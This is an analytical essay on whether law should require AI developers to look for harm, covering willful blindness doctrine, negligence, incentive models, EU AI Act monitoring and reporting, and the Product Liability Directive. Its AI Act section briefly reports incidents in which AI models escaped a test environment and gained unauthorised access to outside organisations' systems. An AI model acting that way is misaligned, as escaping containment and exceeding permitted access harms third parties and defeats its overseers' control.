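# Legal duties on AI developers to find out what harm their systems do

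## Willful blindness and the incentive not to look

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have largely decided for themselves how hard to look for the harm those systems might do. A legal duty to find out takes away part of that decision. The case for such a duty starts with a weakness in existing law. Many rules punish only people who knew what they were doing, so a company can avoid punishment by not knowing.

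Some legal rules require actual knowledge, meaning a prosecutor or claimant must show that the defendant was aware of the facts. Most ordinary criminal statutes in the United States require it, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers on criminal liability. Other rules, usually worded "knew or should have known", require only constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone because a reasonable person in that position would have had it. Strict liability requires neither, so whoever causes the harm is liable, however careful or ignorant they were.

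When a rule imposes liability only for actual knowledge, a developer takes a legal risk by looking for harm. Suppose a developer checks its hiring software for bias against older applicants. If it finds bias, it must either pay for a fix or keep selling a product it knows is unlawful. A competitor that never ran the check has neither problem. Courts close part of this gap with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

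### The Global-Tech test

The leading American statement of the doctrine comes from a patent case about deep fryers, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, which the US Supreme Court decided in May 2011. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the French company SEB held a US patent on a fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its design infringed anyone's patent, but did not tell him the design was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the product. Pentalpha's customer Sunbeam sold the fryers in the United States for less than SEB charged.

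SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, and the Court held that this wrong requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. Eight of the nine justices still found against Pentalpha, holding that willful blindness was enough. Willful blindness requires that a defendant personally believe it highly probable that a fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Pentalpha's president was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the attorney except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability.

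The justices meant the test to be narrow, and their opinion (on FindLaw) distinguishes it from recklessness and negligence, which are lesser kinds of fault. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent one should have known of such a risk but did not. The appeals court had asked only whether Pentalpha showed "deliberate indifference to a known risk". The Supreme Court rejected that standard because knowing of a risk is less than believing that something is highly probable, and because a defendant can be indifferent without actively trying to stay ignorant.

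Justice Kennedy, dissenting, thought even this narrow version of willful blindness went too far. He reasoned that someone can believe infringement is highly probable and still conclude, on balance, that there is none, and that such a person does not know that they are infringing. He thought judges should not extend a statute that requires knowledge to cover a different state of mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) described the ruling as the Court's first use of the doctrine in a civil patent case, and said the standard could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

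### Why the test fits AI developers poorly

Pentalpha had a specific fact in mind, a patent on the machine it had taken apart. An AI developer that has never measured whether its model can help an amateur write a computer worm may have no particular belief either way. Its staff will know that models sometimes turn out to have dangerous abilities, but being aware of that risk makes the company reckless at most. Just Security notes that generative models can show capabilities their creators did not expect, and that this arguably shields developers wherever the law requires knowledge. If so, the less a developer understands its product, the better protected it is under those laws.

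Even recklessness has been hard to prove against manufacturers. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but found no basis for charging Uber.

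The second half of the test causes a different difficulty. Pentalpha acted by commissioning a legal opinion and withholding the one fact that mattered. A developer that leaves an evaluation off its release schedule has only failed to act, and the Supreme Court faulted the lower court's standard because it did not require active avoidance. There is some room for argument, because the Court listed in a footnote several lower-court formulations that it regarded as broadly in agreement. Under the Eighth Circuit's version, ignorance is deliberate if the defendant had notice that crime was "particularly likely" and "intentionally failed to investigate". A manager who strikes out a proposed test in writing might come within those words. But this version still requires notice, and a developer that has not tested its system usually has none.

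Willful blindness is also harder to establish when knowledge is spread across a company. Pentalpha's president knew about the copied design, the missing markings and what the attorney had been told. In a large AI company, a contractor may notice odd outputs, a product manager may set the launch date, and a finance team may cut the testing budget, each without knowing what the others know. In that case, no one person both suspects the harm and deliberately avoids confirming it. *Global-Tech* does not address whether a court may combine what different employees knew and did. The doctrine would still reach a developer whose executives saw an alarming early result and ordered staff not to follow it up, but such cases are a small share of those that matter here.

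### Negligence as an alternative

Negligence law avoids most of these problems because liability depends on what the developer should have done, and the failure to test can itself be the fault. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a company that releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it. Someone then uses the system to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that the company is liable under existing US law. The company could not defend itself by saying that its engineers had never heard of a commonly used test, because the standard of care is objective (Choi, 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*).

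On Choi's account, a reasonable developer need not follow cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet taken up, and tests for new kinds of harm often come from such research. Agreed standards would help, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges in its risk framework that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risks. Choi suggests that courts might instead judge developers by the customs of their field, as they judge doctors. The weakness of that standard is that it would not require a test that no developer runs.

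A claimant must also show an injury and that the developer's carelessness caused it. Careless conduct that has hurt nobody yet gives no one a claim, so no one can use negligence law to force a test before release. After an injury, the developer can argue that further precautions would not have prevented it, and the claimant may struggle to answer because the test results that would settle the point do not exist. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login has been stolen may not learn that AI was involved, and so would not know to sue its developer. Courts may also find a misuse unforeseeable, although public warnings from experts and from the companies themselves make that harder to justify. Claimants cannot recover more than the company is able to pay, and cases take years and mostly settle before they make new law. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation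 over tort law for the most advanced systems if they had to pick one.

### Four statutory answers

A legislature that wants developers to know more has roughly four tools. It can impose a duty to test, which requires developers to run evaluations before release, and a duty to monitor, which requires them to keep checking the system after release, when real users do things that no tester thought of. Both are duties to know, because they apply whatever the company already knows or suspects.

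A duty to report obliges a company to tell an authority about certain events once a reporting trigger is met, such as "becoming aware" of an incident. US drug law has long required anyone running trials of a new drug to send the Food and Drug Administration written reports of serious and unexpected adverse effects. Doctors in a clinical trial are already monitoring the patients, but where nobody is monitoring for harm, a duty to report can leave a company free to remain unaware of it.

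The last tool is strict liability, which does not require a developer to look for harm but makes it pay for any harm its system causes, whether or not it knew. Recent AI laws mix these tools. The European Union's AI Act requires both monitoring and reporting for high-risk systems, the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, and California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report certain safety incidents.

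### An invented example

The following invented figures illustrate how the choice of rule changes a developer's calculation. A test costs $1 million. There is a 20% chance that the system has a defect, and if it does, the test will certainly find it. Repairing the defect costs $10 million, and leaving it unrepaired causes $50 million of harm. The developer cares only about average cost, so it treats a 10% chance of owing $100,000 the same as a certain bill for $10,000, an example used in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002).

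For society the test is a bargain. Without it, expected harm is 20% of $50 million, or $10 million. With it, the total is $1 million for the test plus 20% of the $10 million repair, or $3 million. The developer's own costs depend on the rule:

| Rule | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known defects | $3 million | nothing |
| The same, plus a duty to report known defects ($5 million a report) | $4 million | nothing |
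| Strict liability, victims recover everything | $3 million | $10 million |
| Strict liability, victims recover a quarter | $3 million | $2.5 million |
| Duty to test and report | $4 million | the expected fine |

If developers are liable only for defects they know about, they can avoid liability by not testing, so they don't test. A duty to report defects strengthens this incentive. If each report costs a developer $5 million in lost business and official attention, and testing has a 20% chance of finding a reportable defect, the duty adds $1 million to the expected cost of testing and nothing to the cost of not testing.

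Strict liability makes testing the better choice for the developer if victims collect more than 30% of the loss. If they collect less, because they cannot trace the harm, do not sue or face an insolvent company, the developer again does better not to test. The threshold for negligence is also 30% in this example, but it applies to the chance that a court will blame the harm on the missing test and make the developer pay in full. A duty to test and report works if the expected fine for ignoring it is more than $4 million, so an authority that catches one offender in ten would have to fine each one it catches more than $40 million.

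### What the economic models assume

The strict-liability rows follow a standard result. Shavell explains that an injurer who pays for all the harm it causes has the same total costs as society, and so chooses the level of care that society would want. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) applies this reasoning to the decision to investigate. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports that injurers acquire the socially optimal amount of information under strict liability, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule, including whether liability depends on the decision to become informed or only on the level of care.

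That result assumes that injurers are indifferent to risk and uninsured. Bajtelsmit and Thistle relax both assumptions and find that the private value of information can be negative, under strict liability as well as negligence. A firm that investigates may learn that its activity is dangerous and therefore expensive to run or insure, whereas if it stays ignorant it can insure against that possibility along with its other risks. Insurance does not entirely remove the incentive to investigate, since insurers raise premiums after bad years.

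*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010) models firms that can pay to learn h, the expected harm from their product. It compares a law that compels them to disclose h with one that lets them stay silent. If π(h) is a firm's profit when buyers know h, then with compelled disclosure and no liability for harm, learning h is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to the firm, the average profit when buyers know h minus the profit when they assume the average harm. Learning is worth more under voluntary disclosure because the firm can publish good results and hide bad ones. A firm that remains ignorant also earns less, since buyers are somewhat suspicious of every silent firm. In this model, compelled disclosure therefore leads to less research into risk.

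Polinsky and Shavell find that either compelling firms to disclose or letting them stay silent can be better overall. Compelled disclosure gives buyers the bad news as well as the good. The results are the same under negligence, because firms in the model take the required care in manufacture and so never pay damages. Polinsky and Shavell do not consider a court that finds a firm negligent for failing to investigate. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, because buyers who expect full compensation have no use for the information.

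The model is theoretical and does not measure how much testing any disclosure law has deterred. It assumes that buyers draw rational inferences from a firm's silence, that a firm can prove its results to them, and that the state can at least sometimes discover what a firm knows. It also assumes that the people at risk are the firm's customers, which gives the firm some reason to test even when disclosure is compulsory. The zeros in the invented example are therefore an extreme case. The assumption that customers bear the risk may be too optimistic for AI, because the victim of a computer worm may never have bought anything from the developer.

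Polinsky and Shavell add that compelled disclosure would not discourage firms from investigating if the government could perfectly regulate how much they investigate. A duty to test attempts this, but regulators must know which tests to require. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not find out whether the smoke is toxic.

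## The EU AI Act: monitoring and reporting serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor those systems and report serious incidents. A provider is a body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety-relevant part of a product regulated under Annex I, such as a lift. A deployer is a body that uses a system professionally, such as an employer that screens job applicants with bought-in software.

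Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, the planned collection and analysis of data on how a system performs after release. Providers must gather the data actively and systematically throughout the system's lifetime, under a written plan that is part of the system's technical documentation. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, says the work includes detecting drift in performance and evaluating whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 72 therefore imposes a duty on providers to find out how their systems perform, even when there has been no complaint or suspicion.

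### Deadlines that run from awareness

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, meaning incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms below.

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after awareness |
| A death | 10 days after awareness |
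| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| A "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days after awareness |

These deadlines are outer limits. In an ordinary case, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. A provider that is short of time may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

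All the outer limits run from the day the provider "becomes aware" of the incident, not from the day it should have noticed. A provider that collects no data on its customers' results may never become aware of anything, so Article 73 alone would give providers a reason to stay ignorant, as the previous section described. The article adds that a deployer's awareness can also start the time limits "where applicable", but it doesn't explain when that is. The article's duty to investigate doesn't solve the problem either, because it begins only once someone has reported an incident. Article 72, however, obliges the provider to look, so a provider that gathered no data has breached that article regardless of what it knew.

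### A hiring system that rejects women

Suppose a company sells CV-screening software to 40 employers, and each employer receives applications from 50 women and 50 equally qualified men. The software passes 30% of the men and 20% of the women. A rejected woman sees only her own rejection, and most of the men are rejected too. Each employer sees 15 men and 10 women pass, but a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the software treated men and women alike. Across all 40 employers, 600 of 2,000 men and 400 of 2,000 women pass, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a billion tries.

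Only the provider deals with all 40 employers, so only the provider can easily add up the results. It may first have to ask the employers for the applicants' sex. To run the same check by ethnicity, it would need data that EU privacy law specially protects. The European Union's recent amendment to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

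If the provider's analyst finds the gap on 1 March, the report is due on 16 March at the latest. It goes to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products already on sale, in each country where the incident occurred. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the software in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Retraining the model and overwriting the old version before telling them could therefore break the law, even if the provider meant well. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification. It must also inform the national bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law. The European Commission must be told of every serious incident immediately.

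The Commission filled in some of these steps in draft guidance released for consultation on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* includes almost exactly this case, a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. The draft treats the software as an indirect cause of the harm because the employer makes the final choice but considers only candidates who passed the software's check.

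An employer that spots the pattern first must inform the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's obligations.

Neither Article 73 nor the draft defines awareness, so a provider could argue that it became aware only when its lawyers concluded that the software discriminated, some weeks after the analyst saw the gap. It is also unclear whether the deadline would be fifteen days or the two days allowed for a widespread infringement. Software that discriminates in three member states at the same time could be such an infringement, but the draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, and job applicants' interests do not obviously fit among them.

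### Which rights violations count

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to health, property or the environment only if the harm is serious, but it doesn't state that condition for breaches of fundamental-rights law. The European Commission's draft reads the clause on rights narrowly, so that providers need report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that call for no action. Its examples of reportable infringements include hiring software that excludes candidates by gender.

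On this reading, one woman's rejection is not reportable even if she can prove the reason for it. Only the pattern is reportable, and nobody can be aware of the pattern until somebody computes it, so reporting under Article 73 depends even more on monitoring under Article 72. The reading also fits poorly with the draft's first objective, which is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. An authority that received small reports from several providers might see a pattern that no single provider could. For some providers, the narrow reading determines nearly all of what they must report under Article 73, because the article requires only fundamental-rights reports from makers of medical devices and from Annex III providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

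The Commission's guidance still appears to exist only as a draft. The Act required the final version by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted in late July 2026 that the Commission had not published it.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of the plan's required elements. Regulation 2026/1744 replaces this with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, which will include a template described in the preamble as voluntary. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan. EU legislators wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation, but the change also gives each provider more say over what it looks for. The company in the example could write a plan that tracks uptime and customer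 complaints but never compares pass rates by sex. An authority could object that such a plan does not test compliance with the Act's rules on bias, but it would first have to read the plan and notice the omission.

The amendments also add Article 75(1a), under which some providers report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which passes the information to a national authority. The article covers most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold hiring software based on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, while a start-up selling similar software based on OpenAI's model would report to national authorities.

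Most of the public argument was about dates. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the main requirements for those systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for those uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products. Systems already on sale by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. New copies of an exempt system are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A provider that wants to remain outside the rules therefore has a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if it has faults.

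### What binds providers now

The amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they kept their original date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*, an entry in a database of regulatory changes, lists both articles as applying from that day.

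Others assume that monitoring and incident reporting were delayed along with the other high-risk rules. When the legislators reached their provisional deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed both among the rules due for delay. After the amendments passed, *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*, an article by the software vendor Holistic AI, included post-market monitoring among the obligations that had been "pushed back".

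Digital Policy Alert is right on the literal text, but the duties have little practical effect yet. Until December 2027, the rule that makes hiring software high-risk does not apply, nor do the requirements that Article 72 monitoring is supposed to check it against. The employer's duty to tell the provider about an incident is also postponed. The exemption for older systems may limit the duties further. Apart from the Act's prohibitions, the regulation does not apply to high-risk systems placed on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III". If that date is 2 December 2027 for hiring software, every such product on sale today is also exempt from Articles 72 and 73. This argument is good but not conclusive, because other parts of Chapter III started to apply earlier, which makes the date ambiguous.

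The Commission does not appear to have taken a public position. Its September 2025 announcement gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, but it predates the postponement. A provider that wants to report might also struggle to find the right office, since the Future of Privacy Forum found in July that several member states had not yet appointed their authorities.

### Fines

The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that a provider that fails to report an incident could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its annual turnover. Article 99(4) sets that maximum. It does not name Article 72, on post-market monitoring, or Article 73, on incident reporting, but it penalises providers that lack a proper quality management system, which must cover both. The quality management rules are among those postponed to December 2027. Article 99(1) also requires member states to set penalties for any infringement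 of the Act, so national law can punish a breach of either article directly, and the amounts may differ between countries.

A new Article 75c allows the AI Office to impose Article 99(4) fines on providers under its supervision for infringing any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". The Office can also charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company complies with its orders.

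Whether these sums would persuade a reluctant provider to monitor depends on the chance of being caught. In the previous section's invented example, an authority that caught one offender in ten needed fines of more than $40 million. A ceiling of €15 million is well below that, and 3% of turnover exceeds that amount only for companies with revenue above about $1.3 billion.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

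The Act places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that underlie products such as ChatGPT and that other companies build into their own software. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them.

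Article 55 sets no deadline in days, and the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 leaves this gap to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and to separate guidelines. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code's Commitment 9 requires companies to set up and fund processes to track, document and report relevant information and correct any problems. The commitment applies throughout the model's life, including before release.

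The first real cases came in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute the Act's reach. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

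The AI Office gained powers to enforce these rules in August 2026 and soon sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews first reported the requests in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying that report, says the office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. For the number, it depends on the companies having counted the incidents. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties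 rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

### Is the burden justified?

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act already overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic changes that gave the EU more time. In the preamble to the amending regulation, the EU's legislators concede that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. DLA Piper (2025) also reports complaints from companies that terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, which makes reporting procedures hard to design.

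Most of these complaints are about uncertainty, which clearer and earlier guidance would address. They are weaker as objections to monitoring itself. In the hiring example, the calculation only compares two pass rates. The expensive part is getting usable records from 40 employers, which could strain a small company, although the amendments allow smaller firms simpler documentation. That cost has to be weighed against the harm to the women whom the software wrongly rejects, none of whom can discover the pattern alone. After the hacking incidents, senior Commission officials similarly said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for such security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

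Any estimate of how much monitoring under the Act costs, or how much harm it finds, will be a guess until the high-risk rules have applied for a while. If the EU reduces the Act's requirements further, it would do better to cut documentation than monitoring, because the reporting duty depends on monitoring.

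## The EU Product Liability Directive: when ignorance is no defence

Public authorities enforce the AI Act, but the EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), depends on injured people suing for compensation. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for the harm that defects in their products cause, and Article 4(1) counts software as a product. The directive does not require anyone to monitor a product, but a developer that never looked for a defect owes the same compensation as one that found it and kept quiet.

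Ignorance can still help a developer in court. Under Article 10(1), the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, which is hard when nobody has tested the system. The directive's rules on evidence reduce that advantage but do not remove it.

### Where and when it applies

The directive replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new rules cover software on a device and in the cloud, and the preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. They originally applied to products released after 9 December, while the old law continues only for those released before 9 December, so neither law covered products released on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

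Software released earlier stays under the old law. But the preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and an update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. A developer that substantially changes a 2025 system in 2027 has probably brought it under the new rules.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since become at least the fourth to finish. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), its parliament passed an act on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, while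 Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Several states will almost certainly be late. An injured person there cannot sue a company directly under the directive, because EU directives bind governments and not private parties. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### What makes software defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, so the maker's own beliefs about the product are irrelevant, and a list of warnings does not make an unsafe product safe. Courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop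 unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Failing to foresee the behaviour is therefore a weak defence under the Directive, though it may protect a developer under laws that require knowledge.

Article 11(1)(c) gives manufacturers a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. Software can change after release, so Article 11(2) removes the defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control as long as it is able to supply updates, so a cloud-based AI system may stay within its manufacturer's control for the system's whole life. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue security updates, but a company that leaves a dangerous vulnerability open may have to pay for the resulting harm. The company can avoid liability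 if it supplied an update that the owner failed to install.

Under Article 7(3), a later update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Without that rule, a company might hesitate to fix a fault for fear that the fix would count as an admission.

### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence (Article 9). The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It may require the defendant to compile existing records into a new, understandable document. This is a large change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's files. The law firm Reed Smith warns companies that disclosure may include messages to their in-house lawyers, which many EU states do not treat as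 privileged.

If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective (Article 10(2)(a)). This deters a company from hiding a bad test result, but probably not from skipping the test. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer with no records can truthfully say it has nothing to disclose.

Under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and says that claimants should not have to explain how the system works. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which would help claimants further but may conflict with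 the directive's ban on national variations.

Courts must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs evidence to do so, and a developer that has never tested its system will have little.

### Can a failure to monitor prove a defect?

Courts also presume a defect if the product "does not comply with mandatory product safety requirements" meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred (Article 10(2)(b)). If a provider of a high-risk system ignores its monitoring duty under Article 72 of the AI Act and the system then injures someone, the claimant would want the court to presume a defect from that breach alone.

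The wording weighs against applying the presumption to a failure to monitor, because the product itself must fail to comply, whereas Article 72 regulates what the provider does. A provider could neglect monitoring for years and still have a safe system. But the AI Act requires monitoring to keep systems compliant throughout their lives, and according to its preamble, the directive is meant to tie liability closely to safety rules. A court could rely on that purpose to read the presumption broadly. No court has yet had the chance to decide the point, and the narrow reading looks stronger.

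A claimant would do better to look for a legal requirement that the system itself breaches. The Directive's preamble extends the presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly to support monitoring, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider that built no logs because it never intended to monitor would therefore face the presumption. But the 2026 amendments postponed these requirements, so for now missing logs will not trigger the presumption through the AI Act.

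### The development risk defence

Article 11(1)(e) excuses a manufacturer if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 law contained a similar defence, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). The European Commission objected to a British statute that based the defence on whether a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission feared that British courts would excuse producers who had merely acted reasonably.

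The Court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the law, but it interpreted the test strictly. Producers are judged against the most advanced knowledge, whatever their industry's usual practice, and are presumed to have had it. The knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. To illustrate this, the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, contrasted research in an international English-language journal with a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian one.

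The new directive's preamble adopts the same standard and expressly disregards the company's actual knowledge. A published test that no company uses can defeat the development risk defence. American negligence law, as Choi describes it, requires much less of developers.

*Development risks defence in the digital age*, an article on the draft directive, argues that legislators should abolish the defence for AI products or courts should read it very narrowly, because manufacturers of unpredictable systems could otherwise escape liability. That may overstate the danger. Nobody can predict every answer an AI model will give, but developers can measure how often it is wrong, and they bear the burden of proving that a defect was undiscoverable. The defence threatens claimants more when a system passes every known test and then fails in use.

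It is also unclear which date applies when judging what could have been known. The article refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control, so a company might argue that it can choose the earlier date. The preamble doesn't settle this, because one recital mentions only the period of control and another repeats both options. If the whole period counts, a company that can still update its software is responsible for defects that become discoverable after the sale. That would be the closest the directive comes to requiring companies to keep looking for defects.

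Article 18 lets member states restrict the defence. They may keep existing restrictions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also add new restrictions for specific categories of product if the restrictions are proportionate and serve the public interest, but they must first wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

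### A claim over diagnostic software

In a hypothetical case, a company sells software in 2027 that rates hospital patients' risk of lung cancer from their scans, and issues an update in October 2028. A month later the software rates a woman with an early tumour as low risk. The hospital does not follow up, and the cancer spreads. The company never compared the new version's ratings with later diagnoses.

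The directive applies because the software went on sale after 8 December 2026, and it does not matter that the woman bought nothing from the company. The company would have only a weak argument that a risk rating is just information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The preamble indicates that this exclusion is meant for things like e-books, and here the software itself produced the wrong rating.

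One missed tumour does not prove that the software is defective, since the public cannot expect it to catch every cancer. The patient argues that an update made the software worse. Her scan, her later diagnosis and an expert's opinion that the tumour was visible should make this claim plausible enough for a court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company has an internal report of falling accuracy and withholds it despite the order, the court must presume a defect.

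There is no report in this case, so she has to rely on Article 10(4) and provide other evidence that a defect is likely. Suppose the hospital's records show that the software missed 4 of 100 confirmed cancers before the update and 12 of 100 after it. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about 3% of the time. Those figures would help her a great deal, but Article 9 covers only the opposing party's evidence, so national law determines whether she can get them from the hospital.

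She must also connect the defect to her own injury. If the update explains 8 of every 12 misses, it probably explains hers. Article 10(3) also helps her, because untreated cancer is a typical result of software that overlooks tumours. If the company kept a copy of the 2027 version, it could respond by running that version on her scan and showing that it would have missed the tumour too.

The company's other defences fail. It cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale, because its own update caused it. It also cannot use the development risk defence, because comparing predictions with later diagnoses is a well-known way to find such errors. Even if the doctor who relied on the rating was also careless, Article 13 does not let the company pay the claimant less. If the company built its software on another developer's model and a defect in that model caused the error, that developer may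 also be liable (Article 8).

Not testing has still helped the company a little. If it had measured the drop in accuracy and done nothing, the court could have ordered it to hand over the results. Instead, the patient has to assemble proof from a hospital's files.

### What the directive leaves out

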